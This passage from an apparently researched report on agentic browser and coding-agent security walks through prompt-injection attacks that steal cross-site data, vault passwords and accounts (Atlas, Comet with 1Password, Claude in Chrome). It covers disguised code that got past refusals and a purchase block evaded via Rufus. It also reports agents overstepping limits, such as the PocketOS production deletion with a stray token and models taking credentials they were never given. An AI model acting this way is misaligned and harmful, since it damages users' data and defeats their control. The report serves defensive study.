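| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

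Four products read frames from another origin, and two of them also read the password masked by dots. Chrome could not type until Google released a feature called Auto Browse during the study. When Atlas was not in Agent Mode, it asked for permission to switch to that mode before typing.

Every product, even the most restricted, read pages as the signed-in user would see them. Edge read no frames but could read several tabs from different origins without asking, whereas Brave, Chrome and Claude needed the user to include the extra tabs first. Comet read another tab only if it had the same origin. Only Claude ran its own JavaScript in pages, including inside frames from other origins.

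Conversation history also carried data between sites, because Atlas, Chrome and Comet could use earlier chats when the user was on a different page. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice had liked on pages it had visited before. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that a false statement could persist in the same way. A phishing site might supply a fake telephone number for the user's bank, and the agent could repeat it later without keeping track of where it came from.

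### The working theft on Atlas

The researchers then combined the ability to read a frame with the ability to type, and got Atlas in Agent Mode to send one site's content to another. The attack works as follows:

1. The user opens the attacker's page.
2. The page loads a frame from another site, which contains the data the attacker wants.
3. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
4. The agent summarises both parts and also follows an instruction planted in the attacker's page.
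5. It types the summary, including the frame's content, into a form on the attacker's page.
6. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the data.

The theft also worked in the other direction, with the attacker's content in the frame and the data in the surrounding page. This version is more worrying because a malicious advertisement could use it to steal data from the site that displays the ad. The first version can expose private data only if the target site allows other websites to embed it and the browser sends the user's cookies to the embedded page. Many websites and browsers now prevent one or the other.

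The researchers used their own pages and no real personal data, and they describe the planted instruction as simplified. They found that Chrome with Auto Browse, Claude and Comet could also read across origins and type text, but they did not find an instruction that made the attack work on them. They did not aim to develop sophisticated prompt injections, so the study does not measure how often an attack would succeed.

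They also showed how one site could change another through Claude. An embedded frame instructed Claude to alter the page around it. Only after the user confirmed that it should follow the instruction did Claude use JavaScript to add the words "Summary Done!" to the outer page. The demonstration proves that Claude was technically able to make the change, but not that an attacker could have made it do so without the user's help.

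### Cannot or will not?

A "no" in the table can mean that the software gives the agent no way to do something, or that the model declined to do it. A cleverly written page might overcome the model's refusal, but it can't add a tool that the software lacks.

In Firefox, the limit was clearly in the software. The user could see the full prompt that the browser sent to the model, and it contained the outer page's text but no mention of a frame. Claude's refusal to follow the page came from the model, since Claude could type and cited its security rules as the reason for not doing so. Copilot reported finding no frames in the page content it received. That suggests a limit in the software, but a model's description of its own abilities is weak evidence. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included frames in its summaries in early trials but later stopped, so the researchers suspect that the model,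 not the software, was responsible.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. One success was enough for a "yes", while a "no" meant the agent had failed the first attempt and at least three retries, each in a new chat. The tests could easily have missed behavior that occurs once in 50 attempts.

Wang and colleagues' June 2026 results suggest that some refusals were not very robust. In their main test, the agent first handled private information on one page. The user then gave it an ordinary task on another page, where the researchers had planted an instruction to reveal that information. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact data they had targeted.

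Comet, which had ignored the page's instructions in the Washington test, leaked data with all three models that Wang and colleagues tried. Their counts for Atlas add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs. The rate depended heavily on the destination, with 29 leaks in 30 runs on imitation Google Forms but 12 in 30 on imitation GitHub pages. Perhaps agents enter personal details in forms more readily because forms are normally used to collect them.

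These figures come mostly from artificial pages. The researchers ran Comet and Atlas only three times for each pair of page types, too few to compare individual pairs reliably. They ran BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, 100 times per pair. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model and hand-written instructions, BrowserOS leaked in 3 to 42 per cent of runs on imitation Reddit pages and in at least 81 per cent of runs on the forms.

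Data also crossed between origins without an attacker. When a page embedded a private page from another site in a frame, and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise everything and write the summary into a text box, BrowserOS included the private data every time. It transferred nothing when it visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained a planted instruction. Users may not realise that part of a page comes from another site, though one could argue that they approve the transfer by asking for a summary of everything.

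### How the companies responded

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave all seven companies more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft replied in some detail. OpenAI declined the report because the researchers did not have a complete prompt injection attack. The University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had also declined, and that Anthropic and Firefox had not responded.

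The demonstration is enough to establish the researchers' main finding, that Atlas let data cross between origins once the model followed a planted instruction. OpenAI's reason has some merit, since the instruction was deliberately simple. But although a better model would follow fewer of these instructions, Atlas would still let data cross between origins when the model did follow one.

Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the research, and Microsoft's Edge was among the products with the fewest risky abilities. The researchers published their test pages and prompts, so others can check the results. They also reported that Edge can access tabs freely, which does not favour Microsoft.

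The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In an April 2026 FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise caution, particularly with Claude in Chrome because it can run JavaScript in web pages.

### What has changed since the tests

OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026 and directed its users to the ChatGPT desktop app and the Chrome extension. In October, the company upgraded the extension so that ChatGPT can read across open tabs and, in its Work mode, fill in forms and send messages on sites where the user is signed in. The extension's store page shows about 7 million users, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. The extension needs its own testing because, like Atlas, it reads several sites and acts on them, though the attack on Atlas does not prove that the extension has the same weakness.

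The setting that the researchers used for Claude, "Act without asking", is now called "Skip all approvals". Anthropic advises using it only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task. A newer automatic mode checks each action for signs of prompt injection or data theft and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In manual mode, Claude first proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use, and Anthropic says Claude will not depart from the plan without permission. In Zenity's earlier analysis, however, Claude opened Wikipedia during a task whose approved plan did not include it.

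In December 2025, Google announced a design for Chrome that hides frames from the model unless their origins are on a list for the task. In the Washington tests weeks later, Gemini could read a frame from another origin. The list may not have been active yet, or Chrome may have classified the frame as relevant to the request for a summary.

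## What can an agent do with its access that the user never asked for?

An agent can do damage even if nobody has planted an instruction or stolen a credential. It only has to take an action that the credential permits and the user would have refused. Three sets of actions help to describe this:

- T is what the task needs.
- A is what the user would approve if the agent asked.
- C is what the credential permits.

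An agent can finish a task only if its credentials allow every action the task requires. Users would usually accept a few other actions too. Someone who asks an agent to move a meeting, for example, would probably not object if it also corrected a misspelt room name. The danger lies in actions that the credentials allow but the user would not accept.

A service can enforce only C, because it has no information about the task and A exists mostly in the user's head. Few users could write A down in advance, because they would not think of most of the things they would refuse. Security engineers therefore try to bring C as close to T as they can, a principle called least privilege.

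### Labelling one issue on GitHub

GitHub documents its permissions in enough detail to compare these sets. Suppose a user owns 40 repositories, belongs to no organisation, and asks an agent to add the label "bug" to one issue (an entry in a repository's list of problems and requests). T contains little more than that one change.

The user could give the agent a "classic" personal access token, the older of GitHub's two kinds, which uses broad scopes. The "repo" scope gives full access to private repositories. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, it allows a program to read and write code, manage collaborators and set up webhooks, which are messages GitHub sends to another server when something happens in a repository. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* says that a classic token covers all of the user's personal repositories and those in any organisation the user can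 access. An agent given this token to label one issue could therefore rewrite code in 40 repositories. It could not delete a whole repository, which requires a separate scope.

The newer "fine-grained" token lets the user choose the repositories and set each permission separately. For this task, the user could select one repository and grant write access to its issues. This permission still allows more than the task needs. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for labels*, it also lets a program remove every label from an issue, rename a label, or delete a label from the repository. The token can also read all public repositories on GitHub, which anyone can do without a token.

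In a signed-in browser, the agent can reach all 40 repositories and the account's settings. GitHub asks the user to prove their identity again before certain sensitive actions, such as deleting the account, changing its email address or creating a token. According to GitHub's *Sudo mode*, the site then stops asking for two hours, and each further sensitive action restarts that period. An agent that shares the browser could take these actions during that time without being prompted. GitHub's list of protected actions doesn't mention deleting a repository, though GitHub says the list is incomplete.

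| Access | Repositories the agent can change | Repositories the task did not need | Can it change code? | Can it change account settings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token with the "repo" scope | 40 | 39 | Yes, in all 40 | No |
| Fine-grained token for one repository's issues | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| Signed-in browser | 40 | 39 | Yes, in all 40 | Yes, but GitHub may ask for identity again |

The browser gives the widest access, but creating a webhook on the website triggers the identity prompt. A program holding a classic token with the "repo" scope can create one through the API without involving the user.

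GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens, but they cannot yet replace classic ones for every task. When GitHub (2022) introduced them, some of its APIs still required a classic token or an OAuth app, and a few still do not accept them. A user also cannot use one fine-grained token across several organisations, or use one to contribute to a public repository where they are not a member. Someone who needs a classic token for one of these tasks may well give it to the agent for everything else too.

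### How an agent goes beyond the task

The simplest cause of unrequested actions is a misreading. GitHub's API has one request that adds labels to an issue and another that replaces the existing labels. They take almost the same input and need the same permission. If an agent asked to add a "bug" label uses the second request, it will also remove the "urgent" label that a colleague added. Vague instructions leave more room for error, since "tidy up the labels" could mean renaming two of them or deleting thirty.

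Sometimes the agent understands the request but chooses a destructive shortcut. If a test database no longer matches the program, deleting it and starting again is often reasonable, but if the database turns out to hold real bookings, the agent will have deleted those too.

An agent may also come across a credential meant for something else and use it. The permissions on the token that the user supplied then no longer set the limit. If the agent can read n credentials on the machine, it has

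C = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ,

where Cᵢ is what credential i permits. A fine-grained token for one repository offers little protection if a classic token is sitting in the next folder. This matters most for coding agents. The assistant in NordLayer's case widened its reach this way when it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, although TechRadar did not report that it used the extra passwords.

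### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, published a detailed account that weekend titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

PocketOS was using the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It needed a token to do that and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it also allowed deleting volumes. The agent deleted the production volume and its backups with a single request, which according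 to Crane took nine seconds.

The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the customer has everything back and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. Crane wrote his post before he knew whether recovery was possible, so it overstates the final data loss, though it does not overstate the time lost that weekend.

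Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about Railway's tokens. Crane writes that every token has full authority over the account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that PocketOS had one with account-wide access, the broadest type. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice clear.

Crane's complaint is still partly valid after this correction. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, but only OAuth access has finer permissions for what it can do there. A project token that could manage PocketOS's production domains might still have been able to delete the production database.

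Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The model answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weaker evidence than the request itself, because a model explaining an earlier action produces a plausible account from the text in its context. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, dismissed language models as "story generators" for this reason. One of the rules in the model's list of violations prohibited only destructive Git commands, and the deletion was not a Git command.

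Both writers had interests to protect, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway's post promotes the company's own tools for agents. They still agree on which request the agent sent, and both say that the token allowed it and that Railway's API carried it out immediately.

Crane lists several earlier incidents with Cursor that he did not witness. In one from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Crane says a Cursor employee publicly attributed this to a bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. If so, both the model and the software around it failed.

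### Credentials that nobody gave the model

Anthropic had reported similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 about two months before the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests of the model, reports that the model was sometimes "overly agentic" in coding and computer use and took risky actions without first asking the user. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a separate Anthropic report on rare cases of unauthorised emails and "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use.

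The American Bazaar, a news site, gives two examples from the tests. In one, the model used a GitHub token that belonged to someone else. In the other, it found a Slack token and used it to reach systems that were off limits. *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video by Papirus about the findings, reports that in the GitHub case, the model was asked to make a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code changes. The model was not signed in, and it used another person's misplaced token instead of asking the user for one. Both sources summarise what Anthropic reported, so neither independently confirms it.

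The pull request itself was in T, but the user might not have had the right to approve how the model made it, because a user can let an agent use their own login but can't give permission on a colleague's behalf. GitHub's records may also attribute the action to the colleague.

Anthropic reported a more serious version of this behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026. According to a passage quoted by a reader in Hacker News' *System Card* thread, earlier versions of the model searched for credentials and in several cases obtained ones that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including credentials for messaging and source-control services. This is more serious than what Opus 4.6 did, which was to pick up tokens that people had left within reach. Because the passage concerns earlier versions of Mythos Preview, it is weak evidence about the version Anthropic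 later offered.

### How often does this happen?

These accounts show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often. Anthropic calls the unauthorised emails rare but gives no number in the quoted passage. It reports in its system card that Opus 4.6 had a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour, comparable to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but that overly agentic behaviour in computer use had increased. A user can't work out from this comparison how many tasks in a thousand might involve a stray token.

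Outside the developers' own tests, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, has an entry for the PocketOS deletion. Such a database cannot show how often these incidents happen, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong, and a developer who notices a mistake in time has little reason to report it.

A rate across all tasks could also be misleading, because most tasks give the agent no reason to look for another credential. A user whose project folder is full of keys needs to know how often an agent uses one of them when it gets stuck, and that rate could be much higher.

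Anthropic's examples are fairly credible because it has little reason to invent unflattering findings about its own models. Its conclusion that none of the problems in Opus 4.6 reached a concerning level deserves more caution, because Anthropic was also deciding whether to release the model. The cases all date from early 2026 or before, so they don't show whether later models do this more or less often.

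### Who is to blame?

After the PocketOS deletion, people blamed the agent, the user and Railway, each with some justification.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. PocketOS was paying for Anthropic's flagship model at the time, had written safety rules into its project, and was using an editor whose maker advertised protection against destructive commands. Anthropic already knew that the model sometimes took risks without asking. Crane nevertheless mostly criticizes Cursor and Railway, and leaves the model's responsibility for another article. He argues that instructions to a model are only advice, so the service has to enforce the limits.

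Critics of Crane reply that a person created the token and saved it where the agent could read it. One commenter on Hacker News argued that a company that could not get narrower tokens should have recorded the risk and planned to move to another host, and added that a human developer could have made the same mistake. Railway did offer narrower tokens, which strengthens the case against PocketOS. PocketOS also had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Another commenter asked in response whether anyone tests a new key against every operation in an API before using it. Few people do, and Crane says that Railway gave him no warning.

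The complaint against Railway is that a token created for managing domains could erase a company's data. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. He also confirms that users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but no time to undo one made through its API. He defends the API by saying that it treated the agent's request like one from any automated script, as customers rely on it to do.

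Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself. A commenter on Hacker News thought this odd, because an API has no screen on which to type "DELETE", but agreed that a standard key should not be able to remove a database and its backups in one request. Railway's users were also divided. In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user called the reach of the tokens dangerous, while another said that people who kept their keys out of random files should be fine.

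Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* interprets Railway's post as an admission of some culpability, which seems fair. Within days, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard. If it had done so earlier, PocketOS could have undone the deletion on Friday afternoon, whether a person or an agent had caused it. PocketOS could have prevented this deletion by keeping the token out of the agent's reach. The agent decided to delete the volume, but its behaviour was harder for either company to correct in advance than the missing delay or the accessible token.

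## How can an outsider turn the agent's access against the user?

The PocketOS agent deleted the wrong database by mistake, and nobody gained from it. An outsider can deliberately use the same kind of access by putting text where an agent will read it, without knowing the user's password or token.

### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

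- The agent can read private data.
- It also reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could have written.
- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

An agent that handles mail meets all three, because the mailbox is private, anyone can send messages to it, and the agent can send replies. Willison also gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues filed by strangers, read the user's private repositories, and publish what it found in a pull request.

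The third condition is easy to overlook. An agent that cannot send email may still be able to open a web address that contains the stolen data, and whoever runs the website then receives that data.

Willison was writing about theft. An attacker who only wants to do damage, such as cancelling Friday's meetings, doesn't need the agent to send data out. So for harm in general, the third condition is that the agent can either send data out or change something.

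The attacker also changes which permissions matter. An agent acting by mistake might take any action its credential permits, and most of those actions would do little harm. An attacker will look for the action that benefits them most, so a dangerous permission that the agent would almost never use by accident becomes the most likely target.

Willison argues that these attacks work because models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. By June 2025 he had collected dozens of examples from products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The companies had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. That remedy works when one company controls the whole product. If a user connects one company's mail tool to another's web tool, both companies may be unaware of the combination.

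### Why the attacker does not need the credential

A thief who uses a copied session cookie may set off an alert about an unfamiliar device or country. If an attacker steers the agent instead, the requests come from the user's own browser, after the user has passed every sign-in check. Hiding the credential from the model doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can use the agent's access without seeing the credential.

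But steering gives the attacker control only while the agent follows the planted text, and the user may be watching. In many of the most damaging demonstrations, the attacker therefore uses a few minutes of control to gain lasting access, for example by having the agent share a folder with the attacker or change a password.

### The attack on Comet and 1Password

1Password is a password manager that keeps a user's logins in an encrypted vault, which the user can open through a browser extension or on 1Password's website. To sign in on a new device, the user needs both the account password and a Secret Key, a code that the user's device generates and 1Password cannot recover. In September 2025, Perplexity announced a partnership that brought the extension into its Comet browser.

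Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on this combination, which the researchers reported to both companies that November. It went as follows:

1. The victim received a calendar invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top and planted instructions further down.
2. The victim asked Comet to deal with the invitation.
3. Comet followed the planted instructions to 1Password's website. The extension was already unlocked, so it signed Comet in automatically.
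4. Comet opened an item in the vault and displayed its password.
5. It opened a web address on the attacker's server that contained the username and password.
6. It returned to the calendar and reported that it had handled the meeting.

Zenity Labs calls this a zero-click attack because the victim does nothing after asking the agent about the invitation, which is a normal request. The attack can work even if the victim hasn't used 1Password recently, because the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours in the configuration the researchers tested.

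In a second version, Comet took over the whole account. It changed the password in the account settings to one the attacker knew, while the extension filled in the old one. It then copied the email address and Secret Key from a recovery document that 1Password offers after a password change, and sent them to the attacker. The attacker could then sign in from another computer and read everything in the vault, including API keys and recovery codes for other services.

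The Secret Key is meant to stop someone who has learned the password but does not have the user's device. It gave no protection here because the agent was already working on that device.

### What the two companies changed

1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability. *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) describes an "ecosystem-level risk" that did not break the company's encryption or bypass its controls. It adds that the extension fills in a login only on a matching website, handles one item at a time and does nothing while locked.

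Those limits are useful, but the first two do not cover the main step of the attack. Comet read the password on 1Password's own site, where the vault displays it to its owner. Hall and Sen accept that an agent could view and edit items there, but stress that it could do only what a signed-in user could do. A signed-in user can do nearly everything in a password vault.

1Password added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to its website. According to Zenity Labs, it also added a control that makes the extension get the user's approval, in a pop-up the agent cannot see, before it fills in a password. Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions, made Comet stricter about confirming sensitive actions, and let users name websites where the agent may not operate. The researchers consider the last of Perplexity's three measures the strongest because it does not depend on the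 model's judgement.

Users had to turn these protections on themselves, however. When Zenity Labs published its account, the settings were as follows:

| Setting | Default | What changing it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic sign-in to 1Password's website | On | Stop the agent from entering the vault on its own |
| Time the extension stays unlocked | Up to eight hours | Shorten the period in which the attack can work |
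| Approval before the extension fills in a login | Off | Make the user confirm each login |
| Comet's block on 1Password's website | Off | Keep the agent out of the vault altogether |

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at sign-in such as a code from the user's phone, would have stopped the takeover. The attacker would have had the new password and the Secret Key but not the second proof. Multi-factor authentication would not have stopped the first leak, because the user had already signed in to the session Comet was using, and reading an item required no further proof. 1Password offers a way for Claude to sign in to websites without seeing the password, but an agent that can open the vault's own pages could still read passwords there.

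### Zenity's tests of five browsers

On 5 August 2026, the company presented a larger set of attacks at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* summarises them. All of them relied on ordinary content that an agent might read during a normal task. These are some of the results:

| Product | Where the attacker planted the text | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
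| Claude in Chrome | An email | Copied the Gmail inbox, shared all the files in Google Drive, and helped the researchers take over Slack, X and Claude accounts |
| Perplexity Comet | A calendar invitation | Sent out local files and took over the 1Password account |
| ChatGPT Atlas | A comment under a post on X | Sent phishing messages to every WhatsApp contact, and arranged an Amazon order to the attacker's address |
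| Chrome with Gemini | False entries in the browsing history | Deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon Web Services account |
| Edge with Copilot | False entries in the browsing history | Leaked the victim's entire browsing history |

In the history attacks, a website adds false entries to the browser's history, and the agent later treats them as facts about the user, even if they aren't on the page it is reading. The entries stay until the user clears the history, so the damage may come during an unrelated task.

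The attack on Claude began when the victim asked for a summary of recent emails. One contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them by running JavaScript in the Gmail page. Claude refused code that looked harmful, so the researchers had disguised it. The code copied the inbox to their server while Claude went on to write the summary.

Next, the script shared the victim's Google Drive with the attacker. Zenity Labs notes that this access survives a password change because it belongs to the attacker's own Google account. To get into Slack, the researchers started a sign-in with the victim's address, waited for Slack to email a code, and had the script in the victim's browser read it. Multi-factor authentication is therefore a weaker defence when the second factor is sent to a mailbox the agent can open.

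Claude could do this even in the mode where it asks before acting. Its JavaScript tool did not need the approval that Claude otherwise seeks for a website. In the Google Drive attack, the planted text led Claude to include Drive in the plan it showed the user, who could easily approve it as part of a task that involved reading mail.

### The limit that held in Atlas

Zenity's researchers found Atlas the best protected of the five. It checked pages for signs of an attack, checked whether the user meant to act on a sensitive website, and was supposed to ask before sending a message. According to Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, all three safeguards depended on how something looked, and the researchers rewrote and rearranged their material until it passed.

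Atlas's code prevented the agent from pressing the final button to buy something on Amazon. After failing for a couple of days to get around this limit, the researchers had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase. Rufus placed the order because the request appeared to come from the customer. This made Rufus a confused deputy, much like the compiler in Hardy's 1988 example.

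The block failed because it covered only one button, and the account could still place orders another way. A limit on what the agent may do has to cover every way of getting the same result, which is difficult when the agent can reach all of a website's features.

Rufus also described the order as an Xbox, although the researchers had put a tablet in the cart. They attribute this to an error by Rufus, but SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that they persuaded Rufus to swap a cheap item for an Xbox as part of the attack.

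### Could the companies fix it?

Google patched everything the researchers reported and paid them $1,000, according to SC Media. The other four companies said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, did not think they were worth fixing, or had seen them before. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* adds that some companies defended the behaviour as intended.

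Anthropic closed the first report on Claude in January 2026 as "informative", a label for reports that do not lead to a fix, and ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity Labs says the weaknesses remain. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also describes the findings on Claude and Atlas as unpatched.

OpenAI disputes this for Atlas. It acknowledged the report and the risks of prompt injection in February, and Zenity Labs wrote in August that there was no patch. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*, responded that the company had deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue, and that the new ChatGPT app had the same protections. Both accounts could be true if the update blocked the reported method but not other ways of misleading the agent. OpenAI shut Atlas down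 four days after the presentation, so a new test would have to use the app.

Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, told the press that "this is not a bug we can patch away". Google's patches show that a company can at least close the specific routes researchers report. The best evidence for Bargury's point comes from Comet. After Perplexity blocked its agent from opening local files, Zenity says the researchers got past the block twice by writing the file's address differently. But two gaps in an address filter do not prove that a complete block is impossible.

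The company has an interest in these findings because it sells security software for AI agents, and CTech reports that it announced a $125 million funding round in the week of the presentation. The news coverage mostly repeats the company's own account, so it is not independent confirmation. The fixes by Google and Perplexity are better evidence, since neither had a reason to repair a flaw that did not exist. The University of Washington study also supports the general finding, since it separately got Atlas to carry data between websites.

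The sources also disagree about Gemini. SC Media reports that the researchers could not get it to interfere with the user's local files, but Zenity claims that Gemini gave them control of the victim's computer through a programming tool running on it. Perhaps SC Media meant only that Gemini would not open files directly.

### BioShocking

LayerX, a browser security company, tested whether a game could change what an agent treated as acceptable. It named the technique BioShocking, after the video game *BioShock*, whose main character is brainwashed into obeying orders. LayerX tried it on Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and three smaller agentic browsers called Fellou, Genspark and Sigma.

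In one experiment, six agents were each asked to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so the agents learned that the usual rules did not apply. The last step told them to open a GitHub repository, using the user's signed-in session, and copy out a username and password, which all six did.

The credentials were in a plain text file that the researchers had prepared. A real victim would also have to open the attacker's page and ask the agent to play, which is less likely than asking it to handle an invitation. LayerX does not report how many times it ran the test, so its six-out-of-six result shows that the attack was possible on each product but not how reliably it worked.

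LayerX lists the problem as fixed by OpenAI and "closed / ignored" by Perplexity. It marks Anthropic's entry "patch failed", which presumably means a fix did not stop the attack. The makers of the three smaller browsers did not respond. Most of the companies had still not fixed the problem when Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026) covered the research on 30 June.

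LayerX suggests that agents should ask the user before they read data from a signed-in account. This would probably have stopped the puzzle attack, but only if the software required an answer from the user. In Atlas, the rule about confirming messages was part of the model's instructions, and the WhatsApp attack bypassed it with planted text that appeared to give the user's consent in advance. 1Password's pop-up is harder to defeat because the agent cannot see it. Zenity Labs warns that even a sound confirmation becomes less useful if it appears too often, because people start to approve it without reading.

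### When the attacker can give the agent orders

An attacker who can use the channel the owner uses to instruct the agent can give it orders directly, without planting text. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lost an API key this way in March 2026.

A METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. A flaw in the application's AI-written code switched off the login check without warning, and for several days anyone who found the site could use the agents. METR suspects the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for ones that might expose model keys.

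The attacker asked an agent for its model provider's key, and the agent revealed it. They also added their own login key to the server so they could return. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. The models' developer had given METR the credits for free.

METR did not notice for several reasons. Its evaluations normally use a lot of model time and produce many odd error messages, so the extra activity did not stand out. Its dashboard did not show all users the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding its limits. METR was not paying for the credits, so it received no bill, and it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

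This was theft, unlike the attack in which Comet misused a session. A model that refused to reveal the key might not have helped much, because someone who can add a login key to a server can probably also read its files. A working login check would have kept this attacker out, and storing the key elsewhere would have limited what they could take.

The loss was mostly limited to credits because the key gave access only to public models. METR believes the attacker saw no sensitive information. It has since added spending alerts where possible, restricted use of its credentials on personal machines, and introduced a security review for applications its researchers make public.

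### What does a 1 per cent success rate mean?

Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95 per cent of prompt injections, and calls that rate a failing grade in web security. An attacker can easily keep trying until an injection gets through.

Suppose that each hostile page has a probability p of misleading the agent, and that the outcome on one page does not affect any other. The probability that at least one of n pages succeeds is

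P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each hostile page has a 1 per cent chance of success and the agent reads 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996 per cent. On average, ten would succeed. The attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 pages.

| Success rate per page | 10 hostile pages | 100 hostile pages | 1,000 hostile pages |
|---|---|---|---|
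| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The meaning of a published attack success rate depends on how many attempts the test allowed. Suppose a company reports that attackers succeeded in 1 per cent of scenarios when they had 100 attempts at each. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate per attempt is about 0.01 per cent, and a thousand single attempts would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success. The meaning also depends on whether the attackers could revise their text after each failure and whether the product's filters were switched on.

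An attacker can easily reach 1,000 people, even though any one person is unlikely to come across 1,000 hostile pages soon. The comment on X in the Atlas attack, for example, could have affected anyone who asked an agent to do something from that thread.

The assumption that each page is independent is doubtful, because attackers copy text that works and many users have the same browser and model. An attack's success also depends on the setting. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the same BrowserOS agent leaked data far more often on imitation forms than on imitation Reddit pages, so a single average would have been too low for the forms and too high for the Reddit pages.

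Attackers can also refine an attack on their own copy of a browser and publish only the version that works, as the researchers did with Atlas. A success rate that includes their failed drafts would then understate the danger to users. Companies can test attacks too. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attacks that the company uses to find and patch weaknesses before criminals exploit them. A single patch can stop every remaining copy of an attack.

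In the extreme case, a text has a 1 per cent chance of working on every user's agent and otherwise works on none. If an attacker shows it to 1,000 users, the chance that anyone is harmed is 1 per cent, compared with 99.996 per cent if each agent's outcome were independent. The average number of victims is still ten, but only because there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 users are harmed at once.

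## How can an agent use an API key it never sees?

METR's attacker obtained the model provider's key by asking for it, which worked because the agent could read the key. A credential proxy lets an agent use a key it can't read. The proxy is a trusted program outside the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent's code runs), and it adds the real key to the agent's requests as they leave. The sandbox contains only a placeholder, a meaningless string where a program expects the key. If METR's agent had held a placeholder, with the real key on another machine, the attacker would have received a string that no model provider accepts.

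### Why an instruction to keep a secret is not isolation

A developer can tell the model never to reveal a key, and the model may usually comply. But that instruction is just text in the model's context, and an attacker can plant other text there that contradicts it.

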